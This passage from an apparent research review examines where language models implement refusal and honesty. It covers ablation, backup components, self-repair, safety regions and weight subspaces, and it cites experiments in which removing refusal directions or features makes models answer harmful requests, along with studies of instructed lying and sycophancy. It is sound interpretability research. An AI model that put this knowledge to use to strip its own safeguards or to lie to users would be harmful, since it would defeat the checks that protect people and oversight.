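| Llama-3.1-8B | Head 25, layer 30 (−0.33) | MLP, layer 31 (+0.90) | MLP, layer 29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | MLP, layer 40 | MLP, layer 39 (−0.44) | MLP, layer 38 |
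| Qwen3-8B | MLP, layer 32 | MLP, layer 31 (−0.36) | MLP, layer 32 (+0.48) |

In Llama, the largest effect moved from an attention head to the MLP blocks. In Qwen, MLP blocks dominated under all three methods, but the leading block supported refusal after two of them and suppressed it after the third, training with reasoning. In Gemma, ORPO and training on example answers both left many components with similar effects. Their ranking changed considerably when Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, so which component ranked first in those two cases means little.

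The comparison has some weaknesses. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues used 11,179 prompts for it and 20,000 for the other methods. They resampled prompts but not training runs, and used the same seed throughout, so some of the differences between methods could be ordinary variation between runs. The reasoning-trained Gemma and Qwen models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes their replies harder to compare with the others. The component search covered only the five most influential layers, all late in the network, so it could not have found an early component that moved.

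Other studies that locate safety behaviors also depend on how the model was trained. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) identified safety neurons in models aligned with (IA)³, which trains only factors that scale existing activations. This kind of training may favor different neurons from training that can change every weight, and the researchers say that the effect of full fine-tuning on their safety neurons is unknown.

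The order of training also matters. Son and colleagues taught models to refuse both harmful requests and questions they could not answer. When they taught safety refusals first, the models lost much of their general ability and factual accuracy. Teaching safety refusals second avoided this, so they analyzed the models trained that way. Their finding that the two kinds of refusal share an early stage therefore comes only from models trained in that order.

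Refusal may begin before safety training. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, which had learned to predict text but had no chat training. The base models refused 48% of them on average, and the chat versions refused 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, removing the refusal direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals, and adding the chat model's refusal direction increased them. Chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that these models already had.

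These base models may have been trained on refusals during pretraining, since both came out after ChatGPT, whose replies had spread across the web. Readers of the post also pointed out that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text from its training data, and that the data for Qwen 2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included instructions and text written by earlier Qwen models. But LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. Removing the refusal direction worked in the chat version but not in the base model.

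Chat training may have built a partly new refusal mechanism in LLaMA 1 while amplifying an existing one in Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5. Kissane and colleagues caution that LLaMA 1 is a less capable model, which could account for some of the difference. In a model like Gemma 2, comparing the weights before and after chat training would show where the amplification happened but could miss most of the refusal mechanism.

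## Redundancy and compensation after damage

Suppose that either of two parts of a model, A and B, can make it refuse a harmful request. The middle column of the table shows what happens when an experimenter removes them. The last column shows the results for a model that needs both parts to refuse.

| Parts removed | Either part is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refuses | Refuses |
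| A | Refuses | Complies |
| B | Refuses | Complies |
| A and B | Complies | Complies |

An experimenter who removes one part at a time from the first model would conclude that neither part matters, although refusal depends entirely on the pair. A double dissociation can miss this dependence too. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) points out that the two lesions in a double dissociation are separate experiments, each damaging one place. If A and B can each produce refusal, a lesion to A alone will never impair it.

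### Removing parts together

Joint ablation removes several parts at once, which fills in the last row of the table. The interaction term is the damage from removing both parts minus the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. If losing refusal counts as damage of 1, the term is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 when either part is enough and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 when refusal requires both. A value of 0 would mean that the two contributions add up.

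Geneticists face the same problem, because knocking out one gene often has little effect if a duplicate or an alternative pathway does the same job. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, assign credit to each part with the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among players. If every part is removed and the parts are then restored one at a time, a part's Shapley value is the improvement it brings when restored, averaged over all possible orders.

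When either part is enough for refusal, restoring the first part brings refusal back and restoring the second adds nothing. When the model needs both, refusal returns only after the second is restored. Each part is restored first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is ½ in both models. The Shapley value corrects the mistaken conclusion that neither part matters. It can't show whether the parts are alternatives or have to work together, but the sign of the interaction term can.

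Fakhar and Hilgetag compared removing neurons one at a time with removing them in many combinations, using a small network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. Removing neuron 0 alone barely changed the network's score, yet cutting its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. When they removed neurons in combinations, neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value.

Testing every combination of parts quickly becomes impractical, because N parts have 2ᴺ combinations. Ten parts have 1,024 combinations, but a model with 1,024 attention heads has 523,776 pairs of heads alone, and testing every larger set is impossible. Kaufman and colleagues tested 21 of the 32 combinations of five yeast genes and trained a statistical model to predict the rest, so the accuracy of their Shapley values depends on those predictions. Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 random orders for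 restoring the parts. Sampling is less suitable for a language model, because each head is typically restored while about half of the others are still missing, and a model in that state may be unable to write a sentence or refuse a request.

Another shortcut is to ignore interactions among more than two parts. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) does this when it scores attention heads for pruning, though it calculates the interactions from attention patterns, not ablations. With ablations, the shortcut would fail if three parts could each produce refusal alone. Removing any one or two of them would change nothing, so every single and pairwise term would be 0, and each part would get a value of 0 instead of ⅓.

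In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ask which parts of a model become important once a particular set of parts is removed. They ablate each candidate head twice, first in the intact model and then in a model that already lacks the chosen set, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. In GPT-2 small, with 141 candidate heads, this takes 284 evaluations.

Gong and colleagues tested their new ranking on the "Mary and John" task, where the three main name-copying heads have eight known backups. Removing the three main heads lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The new ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.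 They also prove that a backup that does nothing until another part fails can look exactly like an irrelevant part in the intact model.

The method requires the researcher to know which set to remove first. It was also a much weaker guide in broader tests, where the ranking agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 cases but the average correlation was only 0.12.

### Redundancy, compensation and relearning

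A model can keep or regain a behavior after component A is removed for three reasons. In redundancy, another component, B, already contributes enough to produce the behavior in the intact model, and its contribution stays the same when A is removed. In compensation, B's contribution changes during the same run because A is missing, although no weight has changed. In relearning, further training changes the weights, as when fine-tuning brought back harmful answers in Orgad and colleagues' pruned models.

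Subtractivity is the assumption that damage only removes or impairs components. Redundancy is compatible with this assumption but keeps the test from detecting the loss. Compensation adds no new component, but when component A is damaged, component B behaves differently, so the damaged model is no longer the intact model minus A. Relearning can build new components, which directly violates the assumption.

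An experimenter can rule out relearning by not training the model between the lesion and the test. To distinguish redundancy from compensation, the experimenter can remove A while freezing B's output at its value from the intact run. Freezing B lowers performance further if B was compensating, but makes no difference if the parts are redundant. When Gong and colleagues froze the eight backup heads this way, the correct name's lead shrank by a further 0.57, so these heads compensate.

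### The Hydra effect

Compensation also occurs in much larger models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers respond.

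McGrath and colleagues expected a layer's total effect on the answer's score to be at least as large as its direct effect, because removing the layer should also deprive later layers of information. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, after they replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 added more to the score, and late MLP blocks that normally lowered the score lowered it less. This compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score. They called it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

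This model learned backups even though its training did not use dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. The earlier theory that models learn backups because of dropout therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Since the repair is incomplete, removing one part at a time still provides some information, but less if the experimenter only counts refusals. Suppose removing a part would have lowered the refusal margin from 4 to −1, but later layers repair enough of the damage to bring it back to 2. The margin is still positive, so the model still refuses and the count doesn't change.

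### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single attention heads and on ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and recorded the score of the correct next token. Their measure is

self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score. If the rest of the network stayed the same, removing the head would lower the score by 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

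They found self-repair in several families of models, but its size varied widely from one token to the next, even for the same head. It sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. They identified two causes of self-repair and doubt that it has a single explanation.

The first is normalization. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into scores, it divides the stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so everything else ends up slightly larger after the division. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5. Removing the head leaves 9.5, and if normalization enlarges the rest by 2%, the score is 9.69. The score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other head or neuron has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization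 makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as rough. The size of this effect also depends on the replacement value, since setting a head's output to zero can change the stream's length considerably.

The second cause is what they call anti-erasure. Some neurons partly cancel an earlier head's output. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and a later neuron subtracts 0.3 in response, together they add 0.2. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.2. A few neurons often account for much of this effect, but they differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

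A backup and a canceling neuron can therefore produce the same measurement.

| | Head | Later part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, before removal | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Backup, after removal | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Canceling neuron, before removal | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Canceling neuron, after removal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both cases, ablating the head lowers the total by 0.2 and the formula gives 0.3 of self-repair, but only the backup replaces part of the head's function. In the canceling-neuron case, the drop of 0.2 correctly measures the head's net contribution, and the direct effect of 0.5 overstates it.

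### Opposition already present in the intact model

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair is opposition of this second kind. Deletion allows only a before-and-after comparison, which can't show whether a later part switched on after the deletion or had been responding to the signal all along. They therefore weaken the signal gradually.

Their four chat models judge whether statements are true or false. Each statement has a partner with the same wording except for one changed detail. In each model, one or two "core" neurons account for just over half of the model's margin in favor of the correct answer. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint, 4, carries no information about which of the two statements the model is reading. For the true statement, the dose λ is defined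 by

activation = 4 + 2λ.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, a dose of 0 removes its signal, and a dose of −1 gives it the value from the false statement.

An ordinary ablation also has a dose on this scale, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. Setting this neuron to zero is a dose of −2 on the true statement, which pushes the model toward "false" more strongly than the real false statement does. For the false statement the scale is reversed, so zero is a dose of +2, and the ablation strengthens the correct signal instead of removing it.

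At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later part contributed to the correct answer. A backup that switches on when the signal is lost should stay at its resting level until some dose and then rise. Opposition in proportion to the signal should follow a straight line,

contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" is the contribution when the core's signal is absent and γ is the response to that signal. If γ is negative, they call the part a counterweight, because it contributes more as the signal weakens. If γ is positive, they call it a relay.

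Of the 81 later parts that the core could affect, 68 responded reliably, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. For one counterweight in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted contribution on true statements is −1.06 at the normal dose and −0.33 when the signal is gone. The neuron still opposes the correct answer, though less strongly, so it has not taken over the core's work. Seen alone, the increase of 0.73 could be mistaken for repair.

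Straight lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. This is evidence against a backup that turns on suddenly. A backup that turns on gradually remains possible, because ½ and −½ lie between the fitted doses and a curve predicted the contributions there better than a straight line did.

A gradual backup would also have a negative γ, since it contributes more as the signal weakens. To show that a part was opposing the core, the experimenter must also find that it contributes negatively in the intact model. The featured counterweights in all four models meet this condition.

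The case is weaker for the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the line, all with negative γ. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backup behavior reported there is the release of a coupling that was already active. But by far the strongest response came from one head that earlier researchers had identified as suppressing the model's preferred answer. Gong and colleagues found that the eight backup heads together contributed 0.57 toward the right name in the intact model and 1.68 after the main heads were removed. The two papers define contributions differently, but an increase from a positive starting point looks more like a gradual backup than a release of opposition.

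The dose experiments cover true-or-false judgments and this naming task, not refusal. For the true-or-false task, the researchers chose parts whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "fake", so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. Future studies could run the same test on refusal, with matched harmful and harmless requests as the pairs.

### Refusal features that switch on after damage

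Refusal shows signs of compensation. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B need in order to refuse. When they silenced the sets they found, Gemma gave harmful answers to 33% of 861 harmful requests and Llama to 70%. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen active features had almost no such effect.

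Many features in these sets, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama, were inactive on the requests for which they seemed to matter. Silencing an inactive feature should have no effect, but when Prakash and colleagues silenced only the active features, the number of harmful answers fell to 103 in Gemma and 372 in Llama, or 12% and 43% of the requests. They infer that silencing the active features caused inactive ones to switch on and help maintain refusal. This experiment is equivalent to the freezing test described above, because holding a normally inactive feature at zero freezes it at its intact value.

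It is less clear that these features are backups for recognizing harm. In Llama, 74% of them became active at the formatting tokens after the active features were removed, and about 97% of those did so at the marker that begins the text. These models process text from left to right, so a feature that becomes active at the first position can't be detecting harm in the request that follows. It may be reacting to the unusual activations that the lesion produced, and it could still affect refusal later in the network.

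The evidence is better in Gemma, where the features activated on a wider range of tokens. When the researchers forced them on during harmless requests, Gemma described meditation as harmful and, at higher settings, refused to discuss it. Llama did not refuse, though it sometimes produced a stray "no". A useful further control would silence the active features together with an equal number of other inactive ones. If that also produced more harmful answers, the particular features Prakash and colleagues found would matter less than the general disturbance.

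### Leaving out the central layer

A July 2026 replication of Arditi and colleagues' work tested for redundancy between the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Removing a refusal direction at one layer at a time had the greatest effect at layer 12. The experimenter then calculated a separate direction for each of the 32 layers and removed each from its own layer. Keyword matching detected no refusal in the responses to 97 of 100 harmful requests. When the experimenter repeated the removal on every layer except layer 12, the number was 98. The experimenter concluded that the layers are redundant and that no single one is necessary.

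The experiment tested only one model, and the keyword scoring was unreliable. Some of the remaining "refusals" were compliant replies that contained words such as "cannot". The larger problem is that, even with better scoring, the design can't distinguish redundancy from a single signal that the residual stream carries forward.

The replication's result does not show that layer 12 is unnecessary, because it would have been the same whether or not layer 12 writes the refusal signal. Suppose there is no redundancy, so only one layer writes the signal, and layer 25 reads it. If layer 8 writes it, the directions calculated at the layers in between would all pick up that one signal. Removing it at layer 8 is enough to stop the refusal, so also removing it at layer 12 makes no difference. If layer 12 writes the signal instead and the experimenter leaves that layer alone, the removal at layer 13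 still erases the signal before layer 25 can read it.

A better test would remove the direction only from a layer's own output, before the layer adds it to the stream, and leave the contributions of earlier layers in place. If layer 12 is the only source of the signal, removing the direction from its output should stop the refusal. If several layers can each supply enough of the signal, removing it from one should change nothing, and removing it from all of them should stop the refusal. Freezing the later layers at their outputs from the undamaged model would then show whether they had been supplying the signal all along or began to do so only after the damage.

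## Whether different data and methods find the same place

Experimenters usually locate a safety behavior using one set of prompts and one way of ranking the network's parts. If the location is a property of the model, they should find the same place with other harmful prompts. Li and colleagues tested this for four published methods of finding a safety region.

### Three criteria for a safety region

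Li and colleagues argue that a safety region should meet at least three criteria:

- **Reliability:** changing the region changes how the model responds to harmful requests.
- **Locality:** changing the region leaves the model's other abilities intact.
- **Convergent identifiability:** researchers find the same region from different datasets of harmful prompts, even if each dataset covers a different kind of harm.

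Most earlier studies had checked reliability and locality to some extent, but not convergent identifiability. Li and colleagues measure it by intersection over union (IoU), the number of parts that belong to every region divided by the number that belong to at least one:

IoU = |S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ| / |S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ|.

The IoU is 1 if all the regions are identical and 0 if no part belongs to all of them.

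### Four methods and ten datasets

Each of the three methods that rank individual parts was tested on three or four models, using ten datasets of equal size. One dataset came from the method's original study, and the other nine were samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of questions and answers about harmful subjects.

The first method, from Wei and colleagues, ranks individual weights using either SNIP, the pruning score described earlier, or Wanda, which measures how much removing a weight changes the output. SafeNeuron selects neurons whose removal strongly changes the model's internal representation of every harmful request in the dataset. NLSR trains a LoRA adapter to make the model safer, then selects the largest 20% of the adapter's weights. The fourth method, SafeLayer, looks for a run of neighboring layers.

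Li and colleagues also measured the overlap after subtracting a "utility region", found by applying the same ranking to harmless instructions.

| Method | Parts | IoU of ten regions | IoU without utility parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama and Qwen | Adapter weights | 0.39–0.45 | 0.08–0.09 |
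| NLSR, Mistral | Adapter weights | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| SafeLayer | Layers | No region identified | No region identified |

The ranges for SNIP and Wanda also reflect different cutoffs. In Llama 2 7B, for example, SNIP's IoU was 0.29 for the top 1% of weights and 0.42 for the top 9%.

### What overlap to expect

Li and colleagues compare these figures with the ideal of 1, but it also helps to know what chance would produce. Two random sets that each contain a fraction q of the weights share about q² of the weights and together cover 2q − q². Their expected overlap is therefore about

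q² / (2q − q²) = q / (2 − q).

Two random sets of 1% of the weights would have an overlap of about 0.005. SNIP's figure of 0.29 is almost 60 times as high, even though it measures the overlap of ten regions instead of two. Ten random sets of 1% would have practically no weights in common. Even the 0.01 for NLSR in Mistral is far above the roughly one in ten million expected for ten random sets of 20%.

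A ten-way IoU is a strict test because each added region can only shrink the intersection and enlarge the union. Suppose 100 weights are selected for each dataset, 80 of them shared by all ten datasets and 20 unique to that dataset. Any two regions then have an IoU of 80/120, or 0.67, while all ten together have an IoU of 80/(80 + 200), or 0.29. The SNIP result is therefore compatible with all ten regions sharing 80% of their weights, though the shared portion would be smaller if some of the other weights belonged to several regions.

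Regions can easily overlap more than they would by chance, however, because some weights matter for almost any text. Wanda ranks weights partly by their size, which doesn't depend on the dataset, so the regions it finds would probably overlap considerably even if the prompts had nothing to do with safety.

Subtracting the utility region helps correct for this. In Llama 2 7B, removing the top 2% of utility weights from SNIP's top 1% of safety weights lowered the IoU from 0.29 to 0.18. Shrinking the regions need not lower the IoU. In the example, removing half of the 80 shared weights and half of each unique set would give 40/(40 + 100), which is still 0.29. The drop therefore shows that the weights common to all ten regions were more likely than the others to matter for harmless tasks.

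The remaining overlap is far above chance, so the harmful datasets lead to some of the same weights for reasons that don't apply to the harmless dataset. But those weights may not be a refusal mechanism. SNIP and Wanda score weights on harmful requests paired with refusals, so the weights might only help produce the standard wording of refusals.

### The effect of the prompts

The regions would probably have overlapped less if the ten datasets had come from ten different sources. Nine of them came from the same source and had almost identical average meanings, as measured by a text-embedding model. With SafeNeuron in Llama 3 8B, adding the last of these nine reduced the utility-free IoU by only 3.3%, as if the regions were converging. But when Li and colleagues reversed the order and added the original study's dataset last, the IoU fell by 23.7%.

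They also built datasets that each covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. For SNIP and Wanda, datasets with more similar meanings gave more similar regions (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77). This suggests the rankings partly reflect the subject of the requests. The evidence is limited because five categories give only ten pairs to compare, and the correlations for SNIP in Llama 2 7B were not statistically significant. For SafeNeuron, with 12 categories, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

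The very low figure for NLSR in Mistral may have little to do with safety. NLSR trains a new adapter for each dataset, and different pairs of adapter matrices can make exactly the same change to the model. For any invertible matrix M,

(BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA.

Two training runs could therefore change the model in the same way but have their largest adapter weights in different positions. This doesn't explain why the overlap was so much higher in Llama and Qwen.

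### Safety layers that could not be reproduced

The first of SafeLayer's two stages compares the model's activations on pairs of harmless questions with its activations on pairs of one harmless and one harmful question. In the early layers, the two kinds of pair look equally similar. In the middle layers, they diverge, which suggests that the model has begun to distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones. Li and colleagues reproduced this pattern with all ten datasets, but it shows only where harm becomes detectable in the activations.

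The second stage is meant to find the exact boundaries. The experimenter multiplies all the weights in a run of layers by a constant and counts how many harmless but alarming-sounding questions the model refuses, such as "How to kill a Python process?" The experimenter then extends the run one layer at a time, counting refusals again after each extension. When the constant is greater than 1, adding a safety layer should increase refusals and adding any other layer should reduce them, so the count should peak when the run ends at the last safety layer.

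Li and colleagues could not reproduce this stage. The code for deciding which replies counted as refusals was unavailable, so they tried both keyword matching and GPT-4 as a judge. Neither gave the published number of refusals for the unmodified Llama 2. With other sets of alarming-sounding questions, the peaks moved, appearing at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 in Llama 2 and at layers 13, 16 and 28 in Llama 3.

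Errors in GPT-4's judging are unlikely to explain the shifting peaks, because GPT-4 agreed closely with a human on samples from all four models (Cohen's kappa of 0.88 to 0.98). The shifts are stronger evidence against precise boundaries than against a rough location. Orgad and colleagues disrupted refusal by pruning within a short run of layers, and Li and colleagues themselves suggest that a safety region might be an area without exact boundaries.

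### Comparing one method with another

Li and colleagues compared datasets within each method. They did not compare regions between methods, which would be difficult when one region consists of weights and another of neurons or layers.

One such comparison is between Orgad and colleagues' two sets of refusal weights in Llama, which had an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.02%. This low figure doesn't necessarily mean the sets almost completely disagree, because one was about 2,600 times as large as the other. Even if the larger set contained every weight in the smaller one, the IoU would be only 1/2,600, or about 0.04%.

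The meaning of 0.02% therefore depends on how it was calculated. If it is an IoU, the measure used for the other comparisons, the larger set contains about half of the smaller one, and the methods agree far more than such a small figure would lead readers to think. If it is the share of the smaller set that is also in the larger one, the methods agree less than expected by chance. For sets of unequal size, researchers should report this share along with the share expected by chance.

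### Does safety have its own subspace?

A safety region can also be a set of directions of change in the weights. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a region. They subtracted the weights of a base model from those of its aligned version, which was trained to be helpful and safe. They used singular value decomposition to break the difference in each weight matrix into directions, ranked by how much of the change each accounts for. Some defenses assume that the top directions carry safety and that controlling later training along them would preserve it.

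To test this, they fine-tuned five aligned models, once on math problems and once on harmful answers. They kept only the part of each update Δ that lay along the top k directions,

Δ′ = UₖUₖᵀΔ,

where the columns of Uₖ are those directions. For comparison, they did the same with random directions. The table gives the share of each fine-tuning effect that remained when they kept a quarter of the directions, calculated from their scores for harmfulness and math accuracy.

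| Model | Harmfulness, alignment directions | Harmfulness, random directions | Math, alignment directions | Math, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39% | 20% | 35% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 19% | 43% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35% | 4% | 27% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 12% | 0% | 14% |
| Llama 2 7B | 36% | 10% | 40% | 30% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment directions help learning in general and are not specific to safety. The results from the two smallest models fit this well, since the directions helped harmful training and math training about equally. In the three larger models, the advantage over random directions was greater for harmful training, which hints at some specificity. But math accuracy in those models rose by only 7 to 11 percentage points in total, so a one-point difference in accuracy changes the share of that gain by 9 to 14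 points. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a subspace that serves only safety than against one that favors it.

They then compared the main directions of different updates and found that the harmful update overlapped most with the math update. If safety had its own subspace, harmful fine-tuning should have changed the weights along much the same directions as alignment, only in reverse. The shared training procedure may explain part of this result, because the harmful and math updates started from the same aligned model and used the same settings, while the model's developer had carried out the alignment training. That explanation works less well for another experiment, in which Ponkshe and colleagues did the safety training themselves. There, the safety update overlapped more with the math update than with the harmful one.

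Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate safety subspace in the activations either. Activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with activations from math prompts. This is compatible with the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, as Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge. Their comparison uses the directions that account for most of the variation, and a single direction can control refusal while accounting for very little of it. For the same reason, their tests on weights could easily miss a set of weights as small as the one Orgad and colleagues pruned.

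### How different weights can have shared effects

Low overlap seems to conflict with Orgad and colleagues' finding that pruning weights selected for one type of harm also reduces harmful answers of other types. Their experiment was about generating harmful answers, while most of the methods Li and colleagues tested are meant to locate the source of safe behavior. But the two findings would be compatible even if both concerned the same behavior.

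The weights that the sets share may account for most of the effect of pruning. Suppose malware prompts and hate speech prompts each identify 100 weights, 30 of which are the same. The IoU is only 30/170, or 0.18, but if removing those 30 is enough to stop harmful answers, pruning either set will stop both kinds. Orgad and colleagues found that their sets for different types of harm consistently overlapped more with one another than with a set selected on trivia questions, where the overlap was close to zero.

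Pruning either of two sets can also have the same effects when the sets don't overlap. If a harmful answer requires two steps, pruning one set may disrupt the first step and pruning the other may disrupt the second. Pruning either set then stops every kind of harmful answer.

A third possibility is that many weights are nearly interchangeable, so small differences between datasets determine which ones make the cutoff. If 150 weights matter about equally and each region contains a random 100 of them, two regions will have an IoU of about 0.5. The IoU across ten regions will be about 0.02, even though they all come from the same 150 weights. This explanation would also fit Orgad and colleagues' result for the next-ranked weights.

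An experimenter could tell these cases apart by removing the region found with one dataset and testing refusal on prompts from another, then repeating the test with only the shared weights removed or only the unshared ones. Li and colleagues measured which parts each method selected but not the effect of removing them, and they leave the link between overlap and behavior to future research.

Anyone who tries to protect refusal by freezing a safety region found with one dataset may miss weights that another dataset would have revealed. Freezing every weight found with any dataset would cover more of them, but in the example with 80 shared weights, that would mean freezing 280 weights instead of 100.

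## Evidence on where honesty is implemented

Unlike most refusals, a lie cannot be recognized from the reply alone. If a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may not know the right answer, may be following an instruction to lie, or may be agreeing with a user who suggested Sydney. It may also represent the right answer but fail to express it for some other reason, such as a tendency to start replies with a particular word. If removing part of the network reduces false answers, the experimenter still has to find out which of these causes the removal affected.

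### Separating lies from other false answers

To distinguish lying from ignorance, researchers first check that the model can answer correctly when nothing pushes it to lie. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, kept only true-or-false statements that a smaller Llama model classified correctly with a probability above 0.85. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, asked each question ten times and treated it as known if at least eight answers were right. They used questions with at least eight wrong answers as examples of honest mistakes to compare with lies.

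True-or-false questions can also help show whether a model is lying or doesn't know the answers. A model that doesn't know them scores about 50%, so a model that scores 5% must represent which statements are true to reverse the answers. Campbell and colleagues also scored true and false statements separately, because a model that always says "False" gets 50% overall without lying or telling the truth. Their model had a bias of this kind. When told to lie, it often put filler words before "True" but not before "False", which distorted a score based on its first word. They largely fixed this by writing the opening of each reply themselves.

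Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of the truth. To detect it, an experimenter needs both correct and incorrect user claims. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, therefore varied whether the user's claim was correct, and used only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

Lying is harder to separate from following instructions. One of Campbell and colleagues' "lying" prompts is only an instruction to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones, which could equally be the rules of a game. A lesion that stops a model from following this prompt might have damaged its ability to reverse an answer, or to follow unusual instructions at all. The natural control is to test the lesioned model on harmless instructions of the same form, such as giving the opposite of a word.

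### Instructed lying

Campbell and colleagues looked for the parts of LLaMA-2-70b-chat that make it lie when instructed to. They patched attention outputs from honest runs into lying runs, five neighboring layers at a time. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%. They then left one head at a time out of the patch and found 46 heads whose absence lowered accuracy on 50 scientific statements. Patching only these heads, 0.9% of the model's total, raised accuracy on the full set of scientific statements to 83%.

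The same heads worked less well on other subjects. The patched model scored 64 to 72% on cities, companies and animals, but only 46% on chemical elements and 40% on inventions. Scores below 50% mean the patch disrupted the lying without restoring honest answers. Patching in the opposite direction, from lying runs into honest ones, lowered accuracy to between 9 and 48%. Because both patches act on the same behavior, together they test sufficiency and necessity but do not form a double dissociation. The heads may also have supplied the right answer instead of making the model honest, since an honest run on a statement contains the right answer to it.

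Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, avoided this problem by setting activations to zero, which can't supply an answer. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and traced much of the lying to the formatting tokens between the user's question and the reply. Information about the subject of the question reaches these tokens at around layer 10, and information about the instruction to lie reaches them at layers 11 and 12. The result then passes to the last token at around layer 13. Disrupting the MLP blocks at the formatting tokens in roughly the first 15 layers often made the model tell the truth.

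Huan and colleagues searched for the most influential attention heads and found 12, out of 1,024, whose removal reduced the model's lying to the rate of its ordinary mistakes. They used questions on which the model lied more than 90% of the time when told to and erred less than 10% of the time otherwise. General damage can't easily explain the result, because they counted every reply without the right answer as a lie, including gibberish. The model must therefore have retained its knowledge and its ability to state it. But it would behave the same way if it had simply stopped detecting the instruction to lie.

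There is less evidence on other tasks. Huan and colleagues tested general knowledge after adding a direction that promotes honesty, but not after removing the heads. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 61.3% to between 59.4% and 59.7%. They suggest that lying may share some neurons with creative or hypothetical thinking. A test of fiction writing could check this.

Truth-telling did not depend on the formatting tokens in the same way, so there is a dissociation in one direction. Their measure can't detect the reverse, a lesion that impairs honest answers and spares lies. A model that had lost its knowledge would answer every question wrongly, and the measure would count those answers as successful lies. True-or-false questions would separate the two cases, since the model would have to score well below 50% to show that it could still lie. However, a lesion that impairs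 only honest answers may not exist. If lying means retrieving the truth and then reversing it, any damage to retrieval impairs both honest answers and lies. The one-way dissociation would then resemble the case of HM, who lost only the extra part of a hierarchy.

Yang and colleagues found evidence that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct represents the truth before it lies. At each layer, they computed the direction from false statements to true ones, once under honest instructions and once under instructions to lie. The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, then rotated apart in the middle layers until they were almost opposite. Campbell and colleagues saw a similar reversal in their probes after about layer 23. The early agreement is more informative than the reversal, because some reversal is inevitable. The last layers must encode the word the model is about to say, and a lying model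 says "False" about true statements.

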